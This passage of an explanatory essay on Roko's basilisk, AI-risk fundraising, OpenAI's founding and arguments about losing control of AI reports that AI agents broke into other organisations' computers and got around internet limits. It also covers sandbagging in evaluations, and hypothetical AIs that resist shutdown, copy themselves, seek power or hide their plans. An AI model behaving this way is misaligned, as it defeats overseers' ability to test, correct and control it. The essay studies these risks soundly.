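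LaSota's writing shows that the basilisk once frightened her, but it doesn't show that the idea led anyone to violence. Some accounts of the group say that its fixation on such ideas drove its members to extremes, but the group also held radical views about animal rights, gender and the two halves of the brain, and some of its members had been through a bitter dispute over rent. Many people have heard of the basilisk without harming anyone. The courts have also not decided who committed the killings, and without knowing that, no one can say that the basilisk explains them.

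Two of the six people who died, Emma Borhanian and Ophelia Bauckholt, were associates of the group. The landlord Curtis Lind shot Borhanian dead in Vallejo, California, in November 2022, during what he described as an attack on him by several people with knives and a sword. Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another associate, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania that New Year's Eve. Lind was stabbed to death in January 2025, before he could testify about the 2022 attack. Three days later, Bauckholt and the Border Patrol agent David Maland died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont.

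None of the criminal cases had gone to trial by February 2026, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Several have moved forward since then:

- **LaSota** faces a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive. Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, reports that she has pleaded not guilty, could receive up to 15 years in prison, and is not charged with any of the killings. In November 2026 she chose to represent herself, as Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported.
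- **Michelle Zajko** has faced murder charges over her parents' deaths since June 2026. ABC News reports that the prosecutor doesn't believe she acted alone. She has denied any involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.
- **Teresa Youngblut**, who was with Bauckholt in Vermont, has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, described a September hearing as the first in her case for more than a year.
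- **In California**, prosecutors have charged one associate of the group with murdering Lind, and allege that the motive was to stop him testifying. Two others face trial in January 2027 over the 2022 attack.

What happened is also in dispute. In the Vermont case, officers first said they stopped the car because a database listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. According to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), Youngblut's lawyer says agents already knew the visa was valid when they decided to remove the pair from the car by force. Prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire without warning.

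The man accused of killing Lind used a jail telephone to dictate a letter to Yudkowsky, in which he said he had once been Yudkowsky's follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

### The basilisk as a reason to dismiss AI risk

Critics of Yudkowsky often bring up the basilisk to discredit his warnings about AI. In a passage reproduced by the blog West Coast Stat Views, Carl Brown calls the belief "unhinged" and presents it as an example of the craziness beneath all talk of superintelligence. He notes that it came from the website of Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. The blog's author calls people who lose sleep over the basilisk "True Believers" in magical things.

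This is a weak argument against the book. Roko wrote the post, Yudkowsky rejected it, and most of the forum's users who answered the survey thought it was wrong. Even if they had all believed it, that wouldn't be evidence of whether companies can control the AI systems they build, just as the years Isaac Newton spent on alchemy aren't evidence against his laws of motion.

Brown acknowledges that some people who worry about AI say they don't believe in any version of the basilisk. His better argument is that the story still shows how much power Yudkowsky's community thinks a superintelligence would have. An AI that can reconstruct the dead from the traces they left can do practically anything, and someone who starts by imagining one may not ask what a real machine would need to take over. This is a good reason to check each assumption about what an AI could do, but it doesn't count against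 warnings that assume much less, such as that an AI system might copy itself to other computers or deceive the people testing it.

Brown also worries that people who hear the story keep an impression of an impossibly powerful AI even after someone tells them not to take the torture seriously. If he is right, some people may become more afraid of AI than the evidence justifies, while others may decide that the whole subject is science fiction and stop listening.

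People who want the public to take AI risk seriously therefore have their own reason to regret the basilisk's fame. The researcher Peter Hurford has argued that promoting several strange ideas at once makes each harder to believe, because listeners conclude that the speaker simply has strange beliefs. Many people already find it hard to accept that AI might escape human control, and it becomes harder when the first thing they learn about the people making this claim is that one of them banned a blog post about a future machine that tortures people.

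## The coming AI ruler as a reason to give or invest money

Many people have asked for money because a machine might one day run the world. A donor might give to escape punishment, to make the machine safe, or to make sure the right people build it first. Roko's reasoning applies only to the first of these, and there is very little evidence that anyone has raised money by warning of punishment.

### Pay or be punished

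Bensinger complained in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that nobody could name a fundraiser who had used the threat. RationalWiki's editors had every reason to find one, since they disliked the Singularity Institute and knew its history well, but six years later their article on the basilisk still described no such appeal. The closest it came was a 2013 remark by Michael Anissimov, who had been the institute's advocacy director but had left by then, that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". He was talking to fellow neoreactionaries, members of an anti-democratic political movement, and not to donors.

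A closer case came from outside LessWrong. In 2017 reporters revealed that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, had founded a church called Way of the Future to prepare for a godlike AI. Its website suggested that machines might want to know who had been friendly to their cause, and promised to keep track of who had helped and for how long. Believers could hope that a future AI ruler would favour them, and infer that it might treat others worse. Levandowski later closed the church and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights organization.

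A private appeal might have left no trace, so we can't rule one out. But it would be awkward to make, because a fundraiser would be defrauding donors unless he believed the argument, and if he did, he would think that telling them about it put them in danger.

### Eight lives for a dollar

The Singularity Institute told donors that their money could help prevent a catastrophe. According to RationalWiki, it "used to literally claim eight lives saved per dollar donated". The figure goes back to Anna Salamon, who worked there before she ran the Center for Applied Rationality. In the closing talk at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit, on the value of rough calculations, she told the audience that $100 of funding would save something like 800 lives. The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter found the talk underwhelming, wrote that she put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives affected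 at about 7 billion, and ended by urging people to fund AI research and the institute.

Salamon gave the same figure to a LessWrong reader who had $1,000 to donate and couldn't choose between the institute and the SENS Foundation, a charity that studies ageing. She said she "might very crudely ballpark" the benefit at eight expected lives per dollar, counting only people already alive. RationalWiki's sentence omits that the figure was an average and a very crude estimate.

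Her reply was otherwise an ordinary charity pitch. She said $1,000 would pay for nearly a month of a junior researcher's time, and listed academic papers, conference grants and a popular book among the projects that needed money. She also suggested the reader consider a rival, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Saving eight lives per dollar, out of 7 billion, would mean that each dollar lowers the chance of human extinction by about one in 900 million. The institute was spending around $500,000 a year, according to an interview its staff gave to the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). By the same estimate, doubling that budget for a year would have lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 1,750. Some LessWrong readers found this believable. Others replied that when a quick calculation produces such a huge benefit, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the calculation. GiveWell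 expected one of its favourite health charities at the time to save lives for a little under $1,000 each, so the estimate would make the institute about 8,000 times as effective.

A 7% chance of losing 7 billion people is an expected loss of 490 million lives. If every dollar saved eight lives, about $61 million would remove the whole danger. Donors, governments and companies have since spent far more than that on AI safety without removing it. Either later dollars did much less good than the first, or the estimate of eight lives per dollar was far too high.

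The calculation looks like Pascal's mugging, since one dollar will almost certainly change nothing. But small donations add up, and a sceptic can investigate the institute's case, unlike the mugger's claim to magic powers, by asking what it would do with another half a million dollars and whether research of that kind has ever prevented anything.

The institute's public appeals were similar in tone. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) promised that backers, including PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek, would match donations dollar for dollar. It invited readers to "double your impact", a phrase any charity might use.

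Fear did play a part. RationalWiki reports that in 2014 the institute, by then called MIRI, asked LessWrong's users for frightening ways an AI could take over the world, to use in its marketing. But those stories threatened everyone, including donors, so a donation could protect the donor only by protecting everyone else too, whereas a payment to the basilisk would protect only the person who paid.

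### OpenAI and the fear of a dictator

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and several others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory.

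The rival they had in mind was DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. In a 2016 email, which appears in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Keeping up with Google was expensive. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. The founders agreed that they needed a company that could take money from investors, but then fell out over who would control it.

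On 20 September Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman sent Musk an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI existed to bring about a good future and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship. So they said it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied within minutes that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

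The dictator in this email is a person who controls an AI, as in an AI-enabled coup, not the AI itself. Nobody mentions punishing people who don't contribute.

OpenAI (2024) chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, and released them under the headline "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", so they need careful reading. Even this selection doesn't fully support the charge that he wanted absolute control. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that this would change quickly, and described a board of sixteen on which he would have a quarter of the influence. Brockman and Sutskever confessed that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions.

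By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that some people were willing to donate and that there was "very large appetite for investments". Musk left the board the next month, and at the end of the year he told his former colleagues that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it. The effort to keep Google from winning the race added three competitors to it. OpenAI opened a profit-making arm in 2019 and took investment from Microsoft, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

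Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. He asked the court to remove both men and to make OpenAI pay back more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that an advisory jury took about 90 minutes in May 2026 to decide that he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed. Musk complained that he lost on "a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

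Musk is right that the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, the verdict form instructed jurors to skip that question once they had found that the claims had been filed too late. When the commentary appeared, Musk had not yet filed an appeal. His separate claims about unfair competition were still pending, though the judge had expressed doubts about them because of the "fierce competition" in AI.

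### A race with no punisher

OpenAI's founders, like believers in the popular basilisk, concluded that they should help build the AI soon. They were responding to ordinary competition, like a weaver who must buy a power loom because his neighbour has one. A small model with invented figures shows how this works.

Two developers, A and B, can each wait for more safety tests or hurry. If both wait, each has an even chance of taking the lead, and the chance of a disaster is 5%. If only one hurries, it takes the lead, and the chance of a disaster is 15%. If both hurry, their chances of leading are again even, but the chance of a disaster is 30%. Each developer scores leading as 100, trailing as 20 and a disaster as 0. If both wait, each developer's expected score is 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57.

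| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 57, B gets 57 | A gets 17, B gets 85 |
| A hurries | A gets 85, B gets 17 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both hurry and get 42 each, although they would both have preferred to wait and get 57 each. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even if neither developer fears what a future machine might do to it for waiting.

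But these developers rate a disaster as only slightly worse than coming second, which is strange if the disaster would kill them. The result changes when they give the disaster a more realistic score, and changes again if they also dread a world run by their rival, as Musk did.

| How each developer scores the outcomes | Both wait | It hurries alone | It waits alone | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
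| Trailing 20, disaster 0 | 57 | 85 | 17 | 42 |
| Trailing 20, disaster −300 | 42 | 40 | −28 | −48 |
| Trailing −100, disaster −300 | −15 | 40 | −130 | −90 |

When a disaster counts as −300 and trailing still counts as 20, each developer does better by waiting, whatever the other does. When trailing counts as −100, hurrying is the better choice again, and both developers end up at −90 when they could have had −15. In this model, fear of somebody else's AI dictatorship can push developers into a race that fear of AI alone would have prevented.

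Real developers can talk to each other, check what the others are doing and ask governments to make everyone wait, so they are less trapped than the developers in the model. On the other hand, the developers in the model all agree about the risks. In reality, each developer can think its own AI would be safer than a rival's, and so they can all believe at the same time that hurrying makes the world safer.

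In a 2018 email to Musk, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He also proposed custom AI chips, a massive data centre and an increase in staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

### The charge that doom sells

Some critics think that warnings about dangerous AI benefit the companies that make it. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and presents them as dangers. If a company claims that its software can control what people buy, a critic who warns that the software will enslave us has repeated the claim, and nobody has checked whether it is true. Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists, before ChatGPT existed, but his argument applies just as well to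 a company that calls its own product dangerously powerful.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that people who promise paradise through AGI and people who warn that it could destroy us belong to the same movement, whose ideas they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, this movement started the race to build AGI, and its members use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for harm that AI companies are already causing. They want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody knows how to test a machine meant to do everything.

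The histories of the Singularity Institute and OpenAI support part of this account. Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence before he began warning about one, and Musk funded OpenAI because he was frightened of another laboratory. But ideas with objectionable origins can still be true, so the link to eugenics doesn't settle whether people can control AI.

Albert Burneko uses the basilisk to criticize the AI industry in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026). He was responding to two Anthropic engineers who had written on Twitter that AI could kill everyone, one of whom put the chance above 10% within a decade. Burneko finds this claim laughable when made about today's chatbots, and he notes that most people who make it keep building AI. He argues that they want everyone to accept AI as inevitable and ask only how to build it, not whether to. He considers this the basilisk's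 "basic trick", because treating the future as settled makes people forget that they could refuse.

Altman's first email to Musk is good evidence for Burneko's point about inevitability. Altman assumed that nobody could stop AI and concluded that someone other than Google should build it. In the model, this is like assuming that the other developer is certain to hurry. If people could rely on everyone else to wait, they would have much less reason to build AI first.

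The emails are also evidence against the most cynical explanation, that the fear is just advertising. Altman and Musk were writing to each other in private, years before they had anything to sell. Burneko allows for this, saying the people he criticizes may truly believe AI could kill everyone.

Even if the people who warn about AI were all insincere, they could still be right. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from people's fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word for something. If an engineer puts the chance of human extinction at 10% and gives no reasons, it is sensible to ask what he gains by saying so, but this question is less useful for an experiment that other people can repeat. Investors in AI also profit when the public thinks it is safe, so the same suspicion applies to them. RationalWiki's article opens with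 a remark by one of them, Marc Andreessen, who says that the smartest people he knows in AI consider the scaremongering "lunacy".

Many of the people who have warned about AI had little to gain from it and no product to sell, so "doom sells the product" is a poor explanation of their warnings. Turing and Wiener had no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Salamon earned about $36,000 a year when GiveWell interviewed the institute. Jacob Coxon, one of the two engineers Burneko mocked, resigned from Anthropic, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. None of them was perfectly disinterested, since a warning can also bring fame, grants or book sales.

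### Pauses and new releases in 2026

Burneko wrote on 9 September 2026 that the industry's alarmists did not want to slow AI down. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with him and that Musk posted, "Dario is right".

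The companies had already stopped some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organizations' computers. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent had got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October.

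A company that only wanted to sound dangerous could have done so without giving up a product launch. But the same companies went on releasing other models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had also weakened its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

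That behaviour fits the model fairly well, because developers who fear both a disaster and their rivals would like everyone to wait but refuse to wait alone. Burneko could answer that pacing still concerns how to build AI, and that none of these companies has offered to stop.

### Where most of the money comes from

The early appeals were tiny compared with what companies now spend on AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. At the third quarter's rate of about $2.3 billion a day, they would spend the Singularity Institute's annual budget in 19 seconds, Musk's $38 million in 24 minutes and Sutskever's $10 billion in less than five days.

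AI companies don't publish the full cost of their safety work, so there is no reliable total to compare with what these four companies are investing. But the world would have to spend more than $7 billion a year on AI safety to reach even 1% of that amount. The comparison is a little unfair, because safety research money goes largely to salaries, while capital spending goes to chips and buildings, some of which have nothing to do with advanced AI. Still, the difference in scale means that a single large investor or government could change the amount of safety research far more easily than the speed of construction.

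Very little of the investment seems to depend on anyone's belief in a future AI ruler. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after they published their quarterly results. Shareholders were worried about the cost. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a Bank of America survey in which only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase their capital spending. If the companies were using talk of doom to win over investors that autumn, it was not working very well. Customers were keener, and none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed at large American companies intended to cut spending on AI.

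## The argument that people could lose control of AI

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are spending money on AI systems that do useful work, and hardly anyone is trying to build an AI that rules people. The argument that people could still lose control starts from ordinary commercial motives. Companies build capable systems that can plan, and deploy them because customers want them. Training doesn't reliably give these systems the goals their makers intended. Power over people would help a system achieve many unintended goals, and people might not correct the mistake in time.

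### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research, broke the argument into parts so that readers could see where they disagreed. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. A chess program doesn't qualify, because winning at chess brings little power and the program has no model of anything beyond the board.

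He then estimated the chance that each of six premises would be true by 2070, assuming that the ones before it were true.

| Premise | Chance, if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
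| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was therefore about 5%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

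He warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His low and high estimates for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Because the result is the product of six guesses, even modest changes to them matter. Lowering each of his figures by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising each by ten, capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. Someone who thinks that progress since 2021 has settled the first two premises, and leaves the other four unchanged, gets about 10%.

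The method may also make the estimate too low. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith listed the conditions for a catastrophe when he could have listed the conditions for lasting safety. Suppose safety requires five things, each 90% likely if the earlier ones hold. The chance of getting all five is only 59%, so the same arithmetic can make disaster look likely. Carlsmith acknowledged this kind of bias, but pointed out that some events do need many conditions, and that an argument with fewer premises may only hide them. He also admitted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

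Barrett and Baum (2016) set out an earlier version of the argument, with more conditions, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. In their tree, a catastrophe requires an AI that improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. It also requires that people fail both to contain the AI and to make its goals safe, that the AI does not make its own goals safe, and that nothing deters it. Carlsmith dropped the requirement of a decisive advantage because many systems could together disempower people without any one of them becoming dominant.

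### Why companies would build systems that plan

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, explains why people will want AI that can pursue a goal without detailed instructions. He gives the example of a lawyer who asks a mechanic to fix an odd noise in his car. The lawyer doesn't tell the mechanic which bolts to turn, because finding that out would cost him more than the repair. Companies already sell AI systems that work this way. One of Thompson's examples is Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic described in 2025 as able to work continuously for several hours.

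Carlsmith's main doubt about this premise was that specialized systems might together do the same work without any of them planning, much as Drexler had proposed. Such an arrangement looks less likely now that AI agents are a major product.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will become much more capable, but doubt that it will soon have much power. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare it to electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly too, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. They also think careless companies lose out in the market. Cruise, for example, lost its permit to run self-driving taxis in California after an accident, while its rival Waymo expanded.

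But a taxi that hits a pedestrian is easy to trace to its company, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against a system that escapes its own developer's control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test rather than while working for a customer.

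### Goals that training does not fix

Developers train a modern AI system until it performs well on some measure, rather than writing a goal into it, so they have no direct control over what it pursues. They may choose the wrong measure, which researchers call outer misalignment. For example, a cleaning robot that scores a point for each gram of dirt it picks up could score very well by emptying its own bag onto the floor and picking the dirt up again. Developers may also choose a good measure but get a system that scores well while pursuing a different goal, which researchers call inner misalignment. For example, an agent trained to reach a coin learned to go to the coin's usual spot and ignored the coin itself.

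Making the system more intelligent wouldn't necessarily help. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any goal, even counting the grains of sand on one island. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Carlsmith gives the example of suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. Making a suicide chess program more intelligent makes it better at losing, without changing its goal to winning. However, the thesis is only about what is possible in principle. Good goals and high intelligence might still usually go together in the systems people build.

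Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a planning system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers need only a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it will actually encounter, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. For these reasons, he gave his premise that safe systems would be difficult to build only a 40% chance of being true.

He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that nobody will trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones.

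How reassuring this is depends on how good the tests are, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several ways they fail. Some models perform worse during evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. In one study, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Those errors had nothing to do with seeking power, but if standard tests can miss bad medical advice, we shouldn't expect them to catch a system that is hiding its plans.

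### Instrumental convergence

A system with an unintended goal might simply be useless. The argument for expecting it to seek power is based on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying in operation. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have such tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

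In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it could play no more chess. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources to play more and better chess.

Today's chess programs can beat any grandmaster, but none of them resists being switched off, because they only choose moves on a board. Omohundro's argument applies to a system that can predict how being switched off would affect its goal, which is why Carlsmith's definition includes an understanding of power.

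Bostrom thought Omohundro's word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Few people feel an urge to fill out a tax return, but most do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they want. Bostrom's more cautious version of the thesis is that some aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include survival and keeping the same goals, because an agent whose goals have changed will stop working towards its present ones. For a program that can copy itself, keeping its goals may matter more than the survival of any particular copy.

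In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express the idea mathematically. In a simple example, a robot reaches a fork in the road. If it goes left, someone switches it off. If it goes right, it can reach any of nine other outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to best serve the robot's goal, going right is better nine times out of ten. Most goals therefore favour keeping options open, and being switched off removes almost all of them.

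In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's establish what the case for existential risk needs. The case requires that AI systems would seek so much power that they permanently disempower humanity, not just that power is useful to many agents.

The robot at the fork shows how large this gap is. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they can reward a robot for accepting shutdown. An agent can also keep its options open without taking anything from anyone. For example, a traveller who keeps her cash has more options than one who has spent it on a non-refundable ticket.

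Whether an AI would try to seize control depends partly on what it can get by cooperating with people. Suppose total control is worth 100 to an AI and a failed attempt is worth nothing. If it can get 90 by cooperating, an attempt makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90%. If it can get only 1, any chance above 1% is enough. A system that wants to finish a customer's accounts has almost nothing to gain from ruling the world, but one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible has a great deal to gain. So defenders of the argument have to show that training is likely to produce goals that an AI can't satisfy through ordinary cooperation with people.

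*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies that Thorstad and another philosopher, Gallow, have shown that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false. The paper argues that the thesis has some truth in it but probably won't always help us predict what an AI will do, because we often can't tell which of two options offers more power unless we know the agent's goal. For example, a laboratory is more useful than a television station for inventing a drug, but less useful for winning an election. An agent with total control would have both. The thesis is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and researchers have not been able to study any system with such a chance.

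### Whether people would correct the mistake

A system that seeks power may not get it. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith was not at all certain that misbehaviour on that scale would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. He expected people to see smaller failures first, such as AI systems stealing money, and thought they might respond with product recalls, laws and international agreements. People have limited technologies before. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

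The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were corrections of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor would add ordinary engineering precautions, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it with other software and building in fail-safes.

Carlsmith also described how correction might fail. AI might improve so fast that people have little time to learn from accidents. If safer methods cost more or produce weaker systems, careful developers may lose out to careless ones. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment because seeking power openly would be too risky, so there might be no early accidents to learn from.

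This last possibility makes the argument hard to test, because we would expect both a safe system and a patient, dangerous one to behave well. But the dangerous system would need to have goals for the distant future, be able to tell when people would catch it, and never slip up. Researchers can look for each of these traits separately.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turned Carlsmith's premises into claims that researchers could check, and found the evidence worrying but inconclusive. At the time, there was no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), there is now evidence that AI systems use limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios. It adds that this evidence concerns "specific component capabilities" and doesn't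 show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

### An AI that would rather tax people

Thompson accepts most of the argument so far, and asks what a superintelligence that cared nothing for people would do to them. In his example, an AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft harshly enough, and would lose less by punishing the AI than by letting it steal, the AI buys the zinc. If no government can punish it but several AIs rule different areas, people can move to wherever the local AI takes least, which gives each AI a reason to limit how much it takes.

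He then considers a single AI that people can neither punish nor escape. It can seize everything now, but people will have little reason to produce much afterwards. Or it can take a smaller share every year. Let *S* be what it gets by seizing everything, *s* what it can take in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year from a tax. Let δ be how much it values something next year compared with the same thing now. The AI prefers to tax people if

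δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 30, taxing is better when δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient enough, because it could back itself up and expect to last a very long time.

Even an AI with only one chance to take people's zinc might have to pay for it, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet. People could threaten to produce only what they need for themselves unless the AI paid in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, can't leave and can't rely on to care about the future.

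His model leaves out the option of replacing people with machines. Suppose replacing them costs the AI 200 now and brings in 50 a year, starting next year.

| How much the AI values next year (δ) | Seize everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 140 | 150 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 290 | 600 | 750 |

With these invented figures, the less patient AI taxes people and the more patient one gets rid of them. Thompson could reply that a superintelligence would gain by leaving work such as making zinc to people, because it would have better uses for its time. This argument, which economists call comparative advantage, shows that people would have something to offer, but not that their work would be worth the land and energy needed to keep them alive. Farmers could still have found work for horses after tractors arrived, but they stopped keeping most of them.

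The model also gives less reason for optimism about human control than about human survival. A superintelligence that taxed everyone for ever would have taken over, and Thompson accepts that it might keep people as slaves, providing healthcare and education if these made them more productive. Carlsmith would very probably count that as an existential catastrophe.

### The claim that everyone would die

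Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain than Carlsmith. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like today's methods, every person on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that training is likely to produce strange desires that nobody chose. Evolution, for example, rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An AI rewarded in training for being helpful might similarly end up wanting something only loosely connected with helping. Yudkowsky and Soares think very few such desires would be best satisfied by a world with living, free people in it.

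People who make this argument don't claim to know how the AI would win. A beginner playing a grandmaster can predict that he will lose, even though he can't predict her moves. They also don't think tests on weaker systems could make us safe, because a system that can't take over may behave very differently from one that can. Developers would have to get the first truly dangerous system right without having practised on one.

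The chess comparison works only if both players start with the same pieces. People would start with the armies, the power stations and the off switches, so a smarter AI could still lose, just as a grandmaster without most of her pieces can lose to a beginner. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because developers can examine their systems and retrain them if they notice an unwanted desire, which was not possible when brains evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers understand far too little of what they find inside those systems.

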